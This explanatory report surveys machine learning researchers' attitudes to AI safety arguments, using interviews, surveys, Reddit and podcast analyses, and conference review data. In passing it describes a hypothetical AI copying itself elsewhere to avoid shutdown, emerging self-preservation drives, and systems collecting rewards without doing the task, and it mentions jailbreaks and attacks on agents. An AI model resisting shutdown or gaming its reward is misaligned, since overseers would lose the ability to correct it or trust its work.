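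Interviewees often answered the alignment argument by saying that ordinary development would solve the problem. Engineers already change a system's objective when it produces something they didn't want, and these interviewees expected that to continue. Others trusted testing to catch faults before release, or thought designers would never write such a crude objective. Some pointed out that humans are badly aligned with one another too. Gates answered that most individual humans have little power, and that humans resemble one another far more than they would resemble an AI.

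The two most common objections to the argument about instrumental incentives were that designers would not set up the objective that way and that humans or other AI systems would be watching. Some interviewees said people could always physically stop the machine. Gates replied that a system able to reason as well as a person might foresee this and copy itself elsewhere. Others proposed not telling the system that anyone could shut it down, but Gates expected a capable system to work that out.

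Some objections were about priorities. Seventeen people said that misuse was a bigger problem than misalignment, and eleven said that AI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. Russia invaded Ukraine during the interviews, which may have made nuclear war seem more pressing. Seven said they would need to know what kind of AGI was coming before they could make it safe. Gates had some sympathy with a related point, that nobody can predict how future systems will fail until those systems are closer. Someone who worried about alignment in the 1950s, knowing nothing about modern neural networks, could hardly have made much progress.

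Opinions also varied by subfield. Of 19 interviewees in computer vision, 57 per cent never accepted the alignment argument, compared with 30 per cent of 19 in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by collecting rewards. Perhaps reinforcement learning researchers find the argument easier to believe because they have watched systems collect the reward without doing the task. However, Gates (2023) warns in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* that the subfield results were more chaotic than any others in the analysis.

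These opinions all predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022. The interviews also predate several impressive models released in April and May of that year. Interviewees who did not expect current progress to lead to AGI were judging the systems of early 2022, and may have dropped that objection since. The replies about testing and oversight depend less on the date because they could apply to a system of any ability.

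### Field's nine statements

Field used a language model to extract the objections and counterarguments from the 42 transcripts, then reworded the top nine as statements that people could agree or disagree with. People apparently answered the survey in the summer of 2024, since Field ran it during a summer fellowship in Cambridge and one of its reading passages came out that June. Most of the safety researchers in the sample were on the same fellowship.

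The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed with each statement, followed by each group's average on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
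| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
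| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field sees two outlooks in the answers. People who regard AI as a controllable tool tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that the risks are overstated. Those who regard it as an uncontrollable agent expect drives for self-preservation to emerge and want technical researchers to worry about catastrophe. The two groups also differ in whether they want AGI. Respondents who wanted it soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted it rated it 1.8.

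These are tendencies, and the sample does not divide neatly into two camps. Since 43 per cent agreed that the risks are overstated and 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Someone who keeps hearing that the risk is 25 per cent but believes it is 2 per cent could reasonably hold both views. The same correlations would appear if people were spread evenly between the two outlooks, with most of them somewhere in the middle.

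### The industry respondents

Of the three groups, industry respondents agreed most that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.57) and agreed least that safety work wastes time (1.86). This suggests that they think the fears are exaggerated but don't object to the research. Even so, of all the statements, they agreed most that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (3.71).

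These averages come from very few people. Field puts the industry share at 16.3 per cent, which would be 18 of the 111 respondents, but the true number seems to be 14. The career percentages fit a total of 86 people, probably because the rest had dropped out before the question about their work. Every industry average in the table is also a whole number divided by 14. If two of those 14 people had answered "disagree" instead of "agree" to the statement about overstated risks, the industry average would have been 3.29, almost the same as the academics' 3.27. The safety researchers' averages fit a group of only seven.

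Larger samples show no consistent difference between industry and academia. Gates found no big gap in sympathy for the two arguments, but cites an analysis of the 2022 AI Impacts data in which industry researchers were more worried. Karanam compared the two sectors in the University College London survey and found no difference between them on existential risk.

### The familiarity test

Field also asked respondents how well they knew four terms from safety research and four from ordinary machine learning, with five possible answers from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The safety terms were the alignment problem, scalable oversight, instrumental convergence and "coherent extrapolated volition", the proposal that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

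The paper's abstract understates how many respondents had heard of instrumental convergence. It gives the share as 21 per cent, but in the results that is the share who knew the term well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, so the remaining 16 per cent must have known a little. At least 37 per cent had therefore heard of the term, plus however many of the 63 per cent had come across the name.

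People who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that the risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers.

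The safety researchers probably account for part of this pattern, because they know the terms and tend to be worried. Their average of 1.29 means that none of the seven can have agreed that we can always turn AIs off. If all seven knew about scalable oversight, leaving them out would raise the 15 per cent to roughly 22 per cent. That is still well below 41 per cent, but it would represent only three or four people who agreed.

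### The reading experiment

A correlation cannot show whether learning about safety research makes people more worried, so Field also ran an experiment. Each respondent rated the nine statements before and after reading one of four short texts, assigned at random.

One group read an excerpt in which Stuart Russell summarises the fears about alignment. Another read part of *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy that is mostly about other technologies. The third read part of *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, vividly describes very powerful AI arriving soon. For comparison, the fourth group read a WIRED article about preventing the misuse of AI, which doesn't mention AGI or existential risk.

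After reading, respondents agreed slightly less that catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more that researchers should be concerned about them, but neither change was large enough to rule out chance. Respondents found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, but no reading clearly changed more minds than the others. Some written comments were scathing. One respondent complained of naive extrapolation from a graph, and another saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

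The experiment was too small to settle much. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so only a large shift would have been detectable. The readings also took less than five minutes, and an engineer who has doubted something for ten years is unlikely to change their mind over a few paragraphs.

### Whether doubt comes from unfamiliarity

Field concludes that some scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises. If so, safety researchers mainly need to explain themselves better. But Field also suggests that the readings changed little because people hold robust worldviews and resist updating them, in which case more explanation may not help much.

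Concern could also lead to familiarity, rather than the other way around. Suppose two doctoral students hear a talk on AI risk. One is alarmed and spends the next month reading about it, while the other thinks it silly and goes back to her thesis. A year later, only the alarmed student knows what instrumental convergence is. A survey would find that the more familiar student is more concerned, although her concern came first. Field questioned people only once, so the survey cannot distinguish this explanation from the preferred one, that familiarity leads to concern.

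Another difficulty is that Field took the safety terms from reviews of the safety literature, so the test partly measures whether someone reads what safety researchers write. People can know an idea without knowing its name. One of the machine learning terms in the test was "empirical risk minimisation", which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data. Much of machine learning consists of doing this, yet 43 per cent of respondents had at most heard of the term. Similarly, 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation would emerge in advanced AI, so at least 14 per cent must have accepted something close to instrumental convergence while hardly knowing the term.

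The argument from ignorance could also be applied to the most concerned respondents, who Field found knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. Field attributes this to their interest in future systems rather than existing ones, but a sceptic could just as well say that they are worried because they don't understand how the technology works. Many AI Impacts respondents did blame people's concerns on misunderstanding. Neither side can fairly blame the other's opinions on gaps in knowledge while excusing its own gaps.

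Gates's interviews provide a better test in one respect, because Gates explained the arguments to everyone before asking for a verdict. Only 41 per cent of the full sample had already heard of alignment. Of those roughly 40 people, about 25 (62 per cent) accepted the alignment argument at some point, compared with 30 (54 per cent) of the roughly 56 who had not heard of it. This is a small difference for a sample of this size.

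These figures support part of Field's claim. Many people who had never worried about alignment found the argument plausible once somebody explained it, so people are sometimes unconcerned because they haven't heard the argument. But more than a third of those who already knew the term never accepted the argument, even after a long conversation with a well-informed and persistent interviewer, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for their doubts.

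People who have studied a question closely also disagree about it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. The interviews were about what would happen if AI took over the work of AI researchers and began to improve itself faster and faster. Field, Douglas and Krueger found many participants through papers and workshops on closely related subjects, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations, so probably few of the 25 were new to the idea.

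Only two participants clearly dismissed the possibility of self-improving AI, and 20 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Yet participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 of the interviews. Staff at the frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics were more sceptical and more often expected major obstacles.

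Participants explained this split in different ways. One former frontier researcher attributed it to having watched progress from inside, where people could see old objections fail one after another. Others said that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, which would produce a split even if nobody changed their mind. Sceptics said that companies answerable to investors have reason to exaggerate. One doctoral student said that an academic who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The study included only seven current frontier employees and nine academics, so Field and colleagues cannot determine how much each explanation matters, but none of them is simply a lack of information.

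Some of the disagreement is about timing. Gates found that expecting AGI to happen at all was close to a precondition for concern. This expectation correlated somewhat more strongly with agreement with the alignment argument (0.28) than having heard of AI safety did (0.19). 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of a catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. Someone who expects a catastrophe in 2500 could know every term in Field's test and still see no reason to support an ambitious safety proposal today.

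## Arguments in forums and podcasts

Discussions on forums and podcasts can show which objections people raise unprompted, rather than in answer to a survey question, and how safety advocates reply. But forum users rarely state their jobs, so researchers who study their comments usually can't tell how many of them build machine learning systems.

### Reddit after ChatGPT

For *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era*, Qi, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected 33,912 comments from 388 subreddits, the user-run forums that make up Reddit. Users posted the comments between 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and 8 June 2023. The researchers searched for keywords such as "ChatGPT", "OpenAI" and "artificial intelligence", but none specific to safety or alignment. Software then sorted the comments into 232 topics. The largest was about whether AI is conscious or intelligent,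 the second was about games, and none of the top ten was about safety research.

Qi and colleagues' best-known finding is that "tech-centric" communities were more polarised than others. They compared the ten subreddits with the most comments, which they divided by name and description. They classed seven as tech-centric, including r/singularity, r/technology and r/ChatGPT. The other three were r/Futurology, r/wallstreetbets and r/slatestarcodex.

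This is a poor way to find practitioners. Anyone who has used ChatGPT can comment on r/ChatGPT, and 44 per cent of the tech-centric comments came from r/singularity, where people discuss runaway technological change. r/MachineLearning, where practitioners are more likely to post, was not in the top ten. The comparison group isn't much like the general public either, since r/wallstreetbets is for people who gamble on shares and r/slatestarcodex grew up around a blog popular with AI safety researchers.

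The measure of polarisation is also weak. Qi and colleagues used a program that reports the percentage of emotional words in a text, and tech-centric comments scored slightly higher on both positive and negative emotion. The larger difference, in negative emotion, amounts to about one extra word in every thousand. Higher averages on both scales do not show that people had split into opposing camps, because a forum in which everyone wrote "I love this and it terrifies me" would also score high on both.

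Qi and colleagues also had ChatGPT label comments as positive, neutral or negative. It scored 0.7 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy when tested on 200 comments that two researchers had labelled by hand. Negative comments outnumbered positive ones in three of the seven tech-centric subreddits and two of the three non-tech ones. This seems to conflict with the University of Rochester's *Who is more polarized about AI*, which reports that people in non-tech subreddits tended to discuss AI as a positive force. Jiebo Luo, who led the research, suggests there that the polarisation comes from commenters' personal knowledge of the issues, but the team did not measure anyone's knowledge.

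A more recent project searched Reddit for subjects closer to safety. Its author collected 7,178 posts from 29 January to 1 March 2026 with 40 search terms, such as "AI alignment", "red teaming LLM" and "AI replace jobs", and removed off-topic communities by hand, which left 6,374 posts. Software grouped similar posts, and the author judged 23 of the groups coherent. They ranged from job losses and European regulation to philosophical arguments about alignment, and the largest held only about a tenth of the posts. The author also labelled how each group framed its subject and checked those labels against ones a language model assigned separately.

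Another program rated the posts' tone. The most negative groups were about immediate problems, such as losing work to AI, AI-generated spam, cheating in schools and loss of trust in particular AI companies. Existential risk was not among them. Tone may be a poor measure of what frightens people most, because a calm post arguing that AI will probably kill everyone could score as neutral, while a furious one about spam would score as very negative. The search terms also partly determined the topics, since a search for "AI replace jobs" will find posts about job losses. The posts came from all over Reddit, and the method did not separate practitioners from other users.

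### What podcast guests disagree about

Podcast guests at least have names and known careers. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyses almost every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Fridman's interviews typically last two or three hours, and many of his guests are AI researchers or technology executives.

Language models did most of the analysis. They summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, then extracted the guest's conclusions and the reasons for each one, including unstated ones. Two models worked separately, and a third compared their results and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions from 364 guest appearances. The models also labelled every reason as a claim about present or past facts, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a value judgement or a definition.

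Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. Koçak and colleagues paired each optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs, and the models classified 82 per cent of the pairs as contradictory. For each contradiction, the researchers looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled everything else.

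On average, 40 per cent of the root disagreements were about cause and effect, 26 per cent about forecasts, 19 per cent about facts and 11 per cent about values. Facts made up a larger share of the reasons that speakers gave, at 39 per cent. Koçak and colleagues note that an earlier project, in which opposing experts argued for months, also traced the dispute to forecasts and causal claims rather than moral conflict.

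One of their examples pairs Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, which would let engineers add safeguards at each stage, and he expects well-behaved systems to help defeat any that go wrong. He compares AI to the jet engine. Engineers started without a general theory of engine safety, but they refined their designs for decades, and the better engines were also safer.

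Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligent system to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more, even as the system modified itself. Engineers can learn from a jet engine's failure how to build the next one, but there may be nobody left to learn from an AI failure that causes extinction.

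LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, so their values do not differ much. Neither has much use for a general guarantee of safety worked out in advance, which LeCun thinks is unnecessary and Yampolskiy thinks is impossible. An engineer persuaded by either could therefore reject an ambitious safety proposal.

The most common argument among the optimists, made by ten speakers, was that no credible path leads to superintelligence soon. Eight said the danger comes from human misuse rather than AI acting on its own. Gates heard both arguments in private interviews. The most common pessimistic argument, made by twelve speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no room for humans.

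Only some of these speakers were practitioners. Others included the economist Paul Krugman, the broadcaster Tucker Carlson and several safety researchers. Koçak and colleagues compared professions across all AI topics and found that technical guests from industry had a little over half the odds that academics had of reaching a pessimistic conclusion rather than a neutral one. But Fridman picks guests who can hold an audience for hours, and those guests may not resemble the engineers who work for them.

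Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. They compared the arguments with summaries that language models had written, so they would not have noticed if a summary had misrepresented the guest. Koçak and colleagues also acknowledge that the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that persuaded them.

### How the exchanges run

Someone on r/MachineLearning asked whether its readers worried about AI safety the way Eliezer Yudkowsky does. One participant later summarised the thread in *Normie response to Normie AI Safety Skepticism*. Many commenters thought the risks too distant to matter yet. The participant replied that people tend to underestimate exponential growth, and that it is better to be cautious when the stakes are this high.

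Other commenters saw no point in aligning AI because they expected companies and governments to abuse an aligned system. The participant answered that preventing such abuse is a job for AI governance, and that the world has enough people to work on both problems. A third group didn't find the arguments convincing. The participant sympathised, but complained that its members seldom explained why, and pointed them to papers and books.

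"Better safe than sorry" is a reasonable answer to someone who admits they are unsure about timing. It is less useful to an engineer who asks what to do, because it supports every precaution equally. Nobody in this account of the thread discusses a particular plan. The account also comes from one side of the argument, so the sceptics may have given better reasons than it records.

An exchange on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, was more technical. One user argued that a language model only produces text, which is inert however clever it is. Danger arises, the user said, only if people repeatedly feed that text into software that acts on it and send the results back to the model, and people have complete control over whether to do so. Another user replied that this was like arguing over which piece of a gun legally counts as the firearm, and that people would of course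 build the combination because it is more useful than the model alone. A third pointed out that people had already built it, since most new AI products were agents with access to tools.

Here the replies do answer the objection. The first user was right that the model needs other software to act, but assumed that people would choose not to connect it to that software.

A commenter on a blog reported that people who used AI in their daily work mostly worried that it barely functioned and that somebody would trust it with something critical. An AI researcher replied that safety researchers knew how badly current methods worked and were worried about future ones. Both could be right, since the first worry was about current systems and the second was about future ones.

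These exchanges show some of the objections people raise and how others answer them, but not how common the objections are. A few users can write much of a forum's discussion. In the Rochester data, 249 people wrote the 1,227 comments from r/aiwars, about five each, while 1,864 people wrote the 2,440 comments from r/technology. Most readers of any thread don't comment, and those who do may feel more strongly than the rest. It is also unclear whether the Hacker News user who called language models inert has ever trained one.

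A dismissive comment is not necessarily a judgement of a proposal. In autumn 2025 jimrandomh posted *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to Hacker News. The book, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligent AI would kill everybody. One user who had just finished it said the chapters on how language models work were shallow, and old news to most people on the site. Someone who agreed with every conclusion in the book could still make that complaint about its explanation. Other hostile comments may be jokes, or reactions to the previous commenter's manners.

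### Whether fear of ridicule kept researchers quiet

People also leave out of forum discussions what they are afraid to say. In 2022 Rob Bensinger argued that this fear was the main reason machine learning researchers did not discuss AGI seriously. Bensinger claimed that many had private thoughts about it but were nervous about whether those thoughts were socially acceptable. AGI sounded like science fiction, and colleagues might take talk of its dangers as an attack on their field, so researchers who became worried seldom told the others.

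Bensinger wrote that researchers avoided the subject by quibbling over the term "AGI", speaking vaguely of curing cancer, putting the matter off to some indefinite future, or saying that prediction was not a scientist's job. Bensinger denied that the core problem was informed disagreement, and proposed that people say bluntly what they thought. The evidence was mostly personal observation.

Some replies came from people who had worked in the industry. A former researcher at a large technology company's AI laboratory recalled that it was a faux pas to mention AGI safety even over lunch. Colleagues found the subject distracting and rude, and associated it with people whose politics they disliked. But someone else at a big technology company said that engineers there were simply busy with everyday problems, and found it so hard to make a model do anything useful that they could not imagine one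 improving itself. Another commenter had read the arguments and was not convinced.

Later testimony partly supports Bensinger. *Facing AI extinction* (2023), a New Scientist article by a researcher with ten years in the field, attributes experts' silence mainly to "cultural and historical" reasons, including earlier cycles of hype. The researcher had once assumed that colleagues must have good reasons for not worrying. The doctoral student who told Field and colleagues about the risk of seeming a crackpot did so as late as 2025.

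Surveys from the time also show that some researchers were very worried. According to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, the share who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 50 per cent or more rose from 3 per cent in 2016 to 9 per cent in 2022. In a 2023 follow-up, *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, Bensinger wrote that researchers' public tone seemed "wildly out of step" with a survey in which half of them put the chance of existential catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. The 10 per cent figure was the highest of the AI Impacts medians and twice the usual one.

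One commenter thought Bensinger was treating people with stricter standards of evidence as if they shared Bensinger's view of the world but acted on it badly. A researcher who writes "10 per cent" on a form may not mention it to colleagues because the number seems too uncertain to raise, rather than because they want to hide it.

The period after ChatGPT's release offers a rough test of whether fear had been keeping people quiet. If it had, they should have begun to speak once the subject became respectable, even if their beliefs had not changed, and this is more or less what happened. The median risk estimate in the AI Impacts surveys did not change between 2022 and 2023, while prominent researchers began signing public warnings about extinction. Podcast guests also became more pessimistic about AI in general, although Fridman may simply have invited more pessimists.

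The test is imperfect because researchers also came to expect powerful AI much sooner over the same period. People talk more about a danger they expect sooner, even if nobody would have laughed at them for raising it earlier.

Fear of ridicule probably did hide some concern in 2022, but Bensinger was wrong to play down disagreement. Gates interviewed researchers in private that year, so they had little reason to fear ridicule from colleagues, and some who already knew about alignment still never accepted the argument.

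## How conferences treat safety papers

Conference reviewers have to read a whole paper, explain its faults in writing and score it, whereas forum users can choose which arguments to answer. Conferences recruit many reviewers from the people who submit papers and try to assign them papers on subjects they know, so a safety paper's reviewers may include safety researchers as well as practitioners. Much of the evidence comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) because it publishes its reviews. ICLR is one of the field's leading conferences, along with NeurIPS and ICML.

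### How review works

All three conferences use much the same procedure. Several reviewers score and critique each paper (ICLR's scale runs from 1 to 10), and the authors reply. An area chair, usually a more senior researcher, then reads the exchange and recommends acceptance or rejection.

ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each. It accepted 27.4 per cent of the submissions. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports a similar acceptance rate of 24.5 per cent.

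Review scores influence these decisions but don't determine them. Paper Copilot's *ICLR statistics* gives an average score of 5.39 for accepted papers in 2026 and 3.96 for rejected ones, yet one paper was accepted with 2.5 and another was rejected with 7. An area chair can also raise an objection that no reviewer made. When some authors asked NeurIPS why they could not reply to such objections, the programme chairs said that letting them do so fairly would add weeks to the schedule.

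Luck also affects which papers are accepted. In 2014 NeurIPS sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, and each committee rejected 57 per cent of the papers that the other accepted. Random decisions would have led each to reject 77.5 per cent.

Reviewers usually expect a new method to beat a baseline, which is an existing method run on the same test. Hendrycks helped explain such norms to safety researchers in a 2022 series of posts on an approach called Pragmatic AI Safety. According to the series, machine learning advances mainly when somebody turns a vague goal into a number that a computer can calculate. Researchers can then notice small improvements and compare very different methods. Human judgements are slower, more expensive and less consistent, so the field trusts them less.

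The account also explains why many researchers distrust theory. Some computer vision researchers spent years treating image recognition as applied mathematics, but success came from neural networks that people improved by trial and error. New methods also replace old ones. Language-processing techniques from before 2018 are almost entirely irrelevant now, and somebody working on AI safety in the late 2000s would have struggled to invent an algorithm that was still useful in 2022, though datasets and trained people stay useful for longer.

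These norms suit some safety work much better than the rest. Suppose a team builds a new filter against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. The team can test it and last year's filter on the same thousand prompts and report which blocked more. But a paper that defines deception for AI systems nobody has built yet has no baseline to beat.

### What the conferences accept

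A dataset released in 2026 covers every paper that the three conferences accepted from 2019 onwards, except those for NeurIPS 2026, for a total of 55,794. Its compilers used a language model to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety, reliability and truthfulness, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2 per cent, as AI safety.

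| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (two conferences) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The compilers describe this as roughly a 25-fold increase in safety's share, but that multiple is fragile because it starts from only nine papers. The rise since 2023 is more than fivefold and starts from a firmer base.

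Interpretability is the largest subfield, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses (286). These four make up almost three-quarters of the total. Adversarial robustness led until interpretability overtook it in 2023. The numbers of papers on testing for dangerous capabilities, monitoring models and deceptive behaviour have all grown from almost zero. Agent foundations, the mostly theoretical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions, has 27 papers in eight years.

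Most of the growth has come from outside the established safety field. In 2019 five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026 the compilers could retrieve the full text of 954 papers and found such a link in only 150, although they estimate that they missed about a tenth of the links. Some of the other authors must be full-time safety researchers at universities, but many are probably practitioners who occasionally write a paper on safety.

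A language model that reads only an abstract has to infer the paper's purpose. An abstract about making a model's answers easier to explain could belong under interpretability or ordinary reliability, and the compilers admit that the boundary is fuzzy. They published the model's reasoning for every paper so that others could check it. The model can't have wrongly included many papers from 2019, since it picked out only nine of 2,701. It may have wrongly included more from recent years, because authors have had more reason to mention safety in their abstracts since ChatGPT made the subject popular. Some of the growth could therefore come from authors describing the same kinds of work in terms of safety.

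The totals are at least plausible. Of the dataset's papers from 2020 to 2025, 3.2 per cent are classified as safety. Roytburg and Miller, who used different filters and a wider set of conferences, found just under 3 per cent for the same years.

The label also covers much more than ambitious safety proposals. A paper on a new jailbreak counts as safety research even if its authors think AGI will never be built. The dataset leaves out workshop papers, company reports and forum posts, where much of the work on more speculative plans appears.

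### Equal scores and unequal decisions

Safety papers' share of accepted papers depends on how many authors submit as well as on how reviewers judge them, so the rising share does not by itself show that reviewers have become more favourable to safety research. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers and accepts 2,500, of which 200, or 8 per cent, are about safety. If authors submitted 500 safety papers, reviewers accepted 40 per cent of them, well above the overall rate of 25 per cent. If authors submitted 1,600, reviewers accepted only 12.5 per cent.

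Even an acceptance rate for safety papers would not reveal bias, because they might be better or worse than the average submission. A fair test would compare papers of equal quality, but nobody has an independent measure of quality. Reviewers' scores are the nearest substitute.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, analysed 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR between 2021 and 2026. They sorted the papers by topic and compared acceptance rates among papers with nearly the same average score. For papers that scored about 5, the average acceptance rate was 52.6 per cent in the five most successful topics and 6.6 per cent in the five least successful.

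Xu and colleagues point out that this is the largest gap they found, not a typical one. It compares the extremes of 55 topics and pools six years in which the meaning of a 5 changed. Paper Copilot puts the average score at 5.12 in 2025 and 4.21 in 2026, so a 5 was slightly below average one year and well above it the next. Area chairs would therefore seem to favour a topic that grew rapidly in 2026. Within 2026 alone, the median gap between two topics among papers scoring 5 was 6.2 percentage points.

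A disruption to the 2026 review process complicates the smaller figure too. During the discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in the review website and released the names of many authors and reviewers. After reports of threats and collusion, ICLR restored the scores from before the authors' replies and gave every paper a new area chair. The new chairs read the existing discussions, so they may have had good reasons to depart from the restored scores.

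Topic still seems to matter. In a stricter test, Xu and colleagues let the relation between score and acceptance vary from year to year, and a paper's topic still helped predict the decision. Chance alone would produce a result that strong about three times in a hundred. They also checked whether some topics had more expert reviewers, whether some communities scored more harshly, and whether fast-growing topics attracted weaker papers. Simple versions of these explanations did not account for the differences. The area chairs may have known things about the papers that the scores left out, so Xu and colleagues do not accuse them of bias.

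They don't single out safety, alignment or interpretability, so the place of these topics in the ranking has to be guessed from related topics. Papers on preventing hallucination, in which a model makes things up, had an acceptance rate of 41.0 per cent in 2025 and 28.7 per cent in 2026, compared with 32.2 and 28.5 per cent for the whole conference. Papers on using a language model to judge other models' answers, one approach to scalable oversight, did about as well in both years. But a category for societal questions and fairness, which ICLR used only in 2024, was among the three with the worst results, although authors may have disagreed about what belonged there.

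Some safety papers may benefit from being on a fashionable topic. In 2026 ten fast-growing topics had an average acceptance rate of 32.5 per cent, compared with 24.6 per cent for ten older topics in decline, although their median scores were almost the same. Safety research on language models has grown quickly enough to share that advantage. Conceptual work probably doesn't benefit, but there are too few papers to test this. The comparison required at least 50 papers per topic with about the same score, and agent foundations has only 27 accepted papers across all three conferences.

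Outsiders can't repeat the analysis for NeurIPS, because authors choose whether to make the reviews of their papers public. Xu and colleagues tried with the 2024 conference and found public reviews for about 4,562 accepted papers but only 268 rejected ones.

### What reviewers object to

The reviews give a better idea of why safety papers are rejected. In *What Makes a Good AI Review?*, Jin (2026) examined the official reviews of 48 safety and alignment papers from ICLR 2026, NeurIPS 2025 and ICML 2025. The conferences had accepted half of the papers. To find out whether AI reviewers notice the same faults as human ones, Jin used language models to extract the human reviewers' concerns. There were 670, or about 14 per paper, and 79 counted decisively against a paper.

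Most of the papers report experiments, but a few also contain theory, and reviewers questioned its soundness. They complained that one paper's main theorem depended on a very strong assumption, that its authors had not tested the method in adversarial settings, and that the method might not work in more complex negotiations. The conference accepted the paper anyway and made it a "spotlight", a distinction given to a small share of accepted work. Reviewers of another accepted paper said it contained a proof that was close to a tautology.

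Missing experiments hurt papers more. One rejected paper proposed a defence for language models. Reviewers thought that its main components merely extended existing ideas, that its comparison left out recent defences, and that testing on two fairly small models was not enough. The area chair treated all three complaints as decisive.

Other reviewers doubted the threat. One accepted paper described attacks on AI agents, and a reviewer found its assumptions about large platforms such as the BBC unrealistic. A reviewer of an accepted benchmark that tested agents in a simulation could not see how anyone would learn about real-world risk from the results. The area chair agreed that this was a limitation but did not think it a reason to reject the paper.

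None of Jin's detailed examples is a complaint that the paper belonged somewhere else. This may be because Jin sampled only papers whose reviews made at least two specific technical criticisms and whose area chair gave clear reasons. A philosophical paper that reviewers dismissed in two lines would not have qualified. Reviewers can also express poor fit as a different complaint, for instance by demanding experiments from a paper whose argument doesn't depend on any.

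These complaints have little in common with the objections Gates heard in interviews. No reviewer in Jin's examples argues that AGI is far away or that people could always turn a dangerous system off. They probably had no reason to, since a paper about a better defence does not need a view on AGI. Reviewers can therefore approve many safety papers without judging an ambitious safety proposal.

### The position paper track and the Alignment Journal

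Authors whose work contains no experiments have two newer options. One is the position paper track at NeurIPS, which takes papers that argue for a view instead of reporting a new method or result. A researcher who has not inspected a model's internals could use it to argue that such inspection will never be enough to certify a model as safe. The track covers all of machine learning, so its popularity is weak evidence about safety papers in particular.

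NeurIPS (2026) received 969 submissions to its position paper track that year and required authors to do most of the writing themselves. Detection software from Pangram flagged every passage as AI-generated in 28 per cent of the submissions, compared with 2 per cent of a sample from the conference's datasets and evaluations track. The chairs rejected 178 position papers without review and asked for evidence of the authors' own work on another 123.

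The chairs argued that machine-written papers leave reviewers to do the checking that authors should have done. This problem is worse for position papers, because a language model can produce a plausible argument in minutes and reviewers have no results to test it against. A conference that accepts position papers therefore makes room for conceptual safety work, but reviewers have more trouble picking that work out from machine-written submissions.

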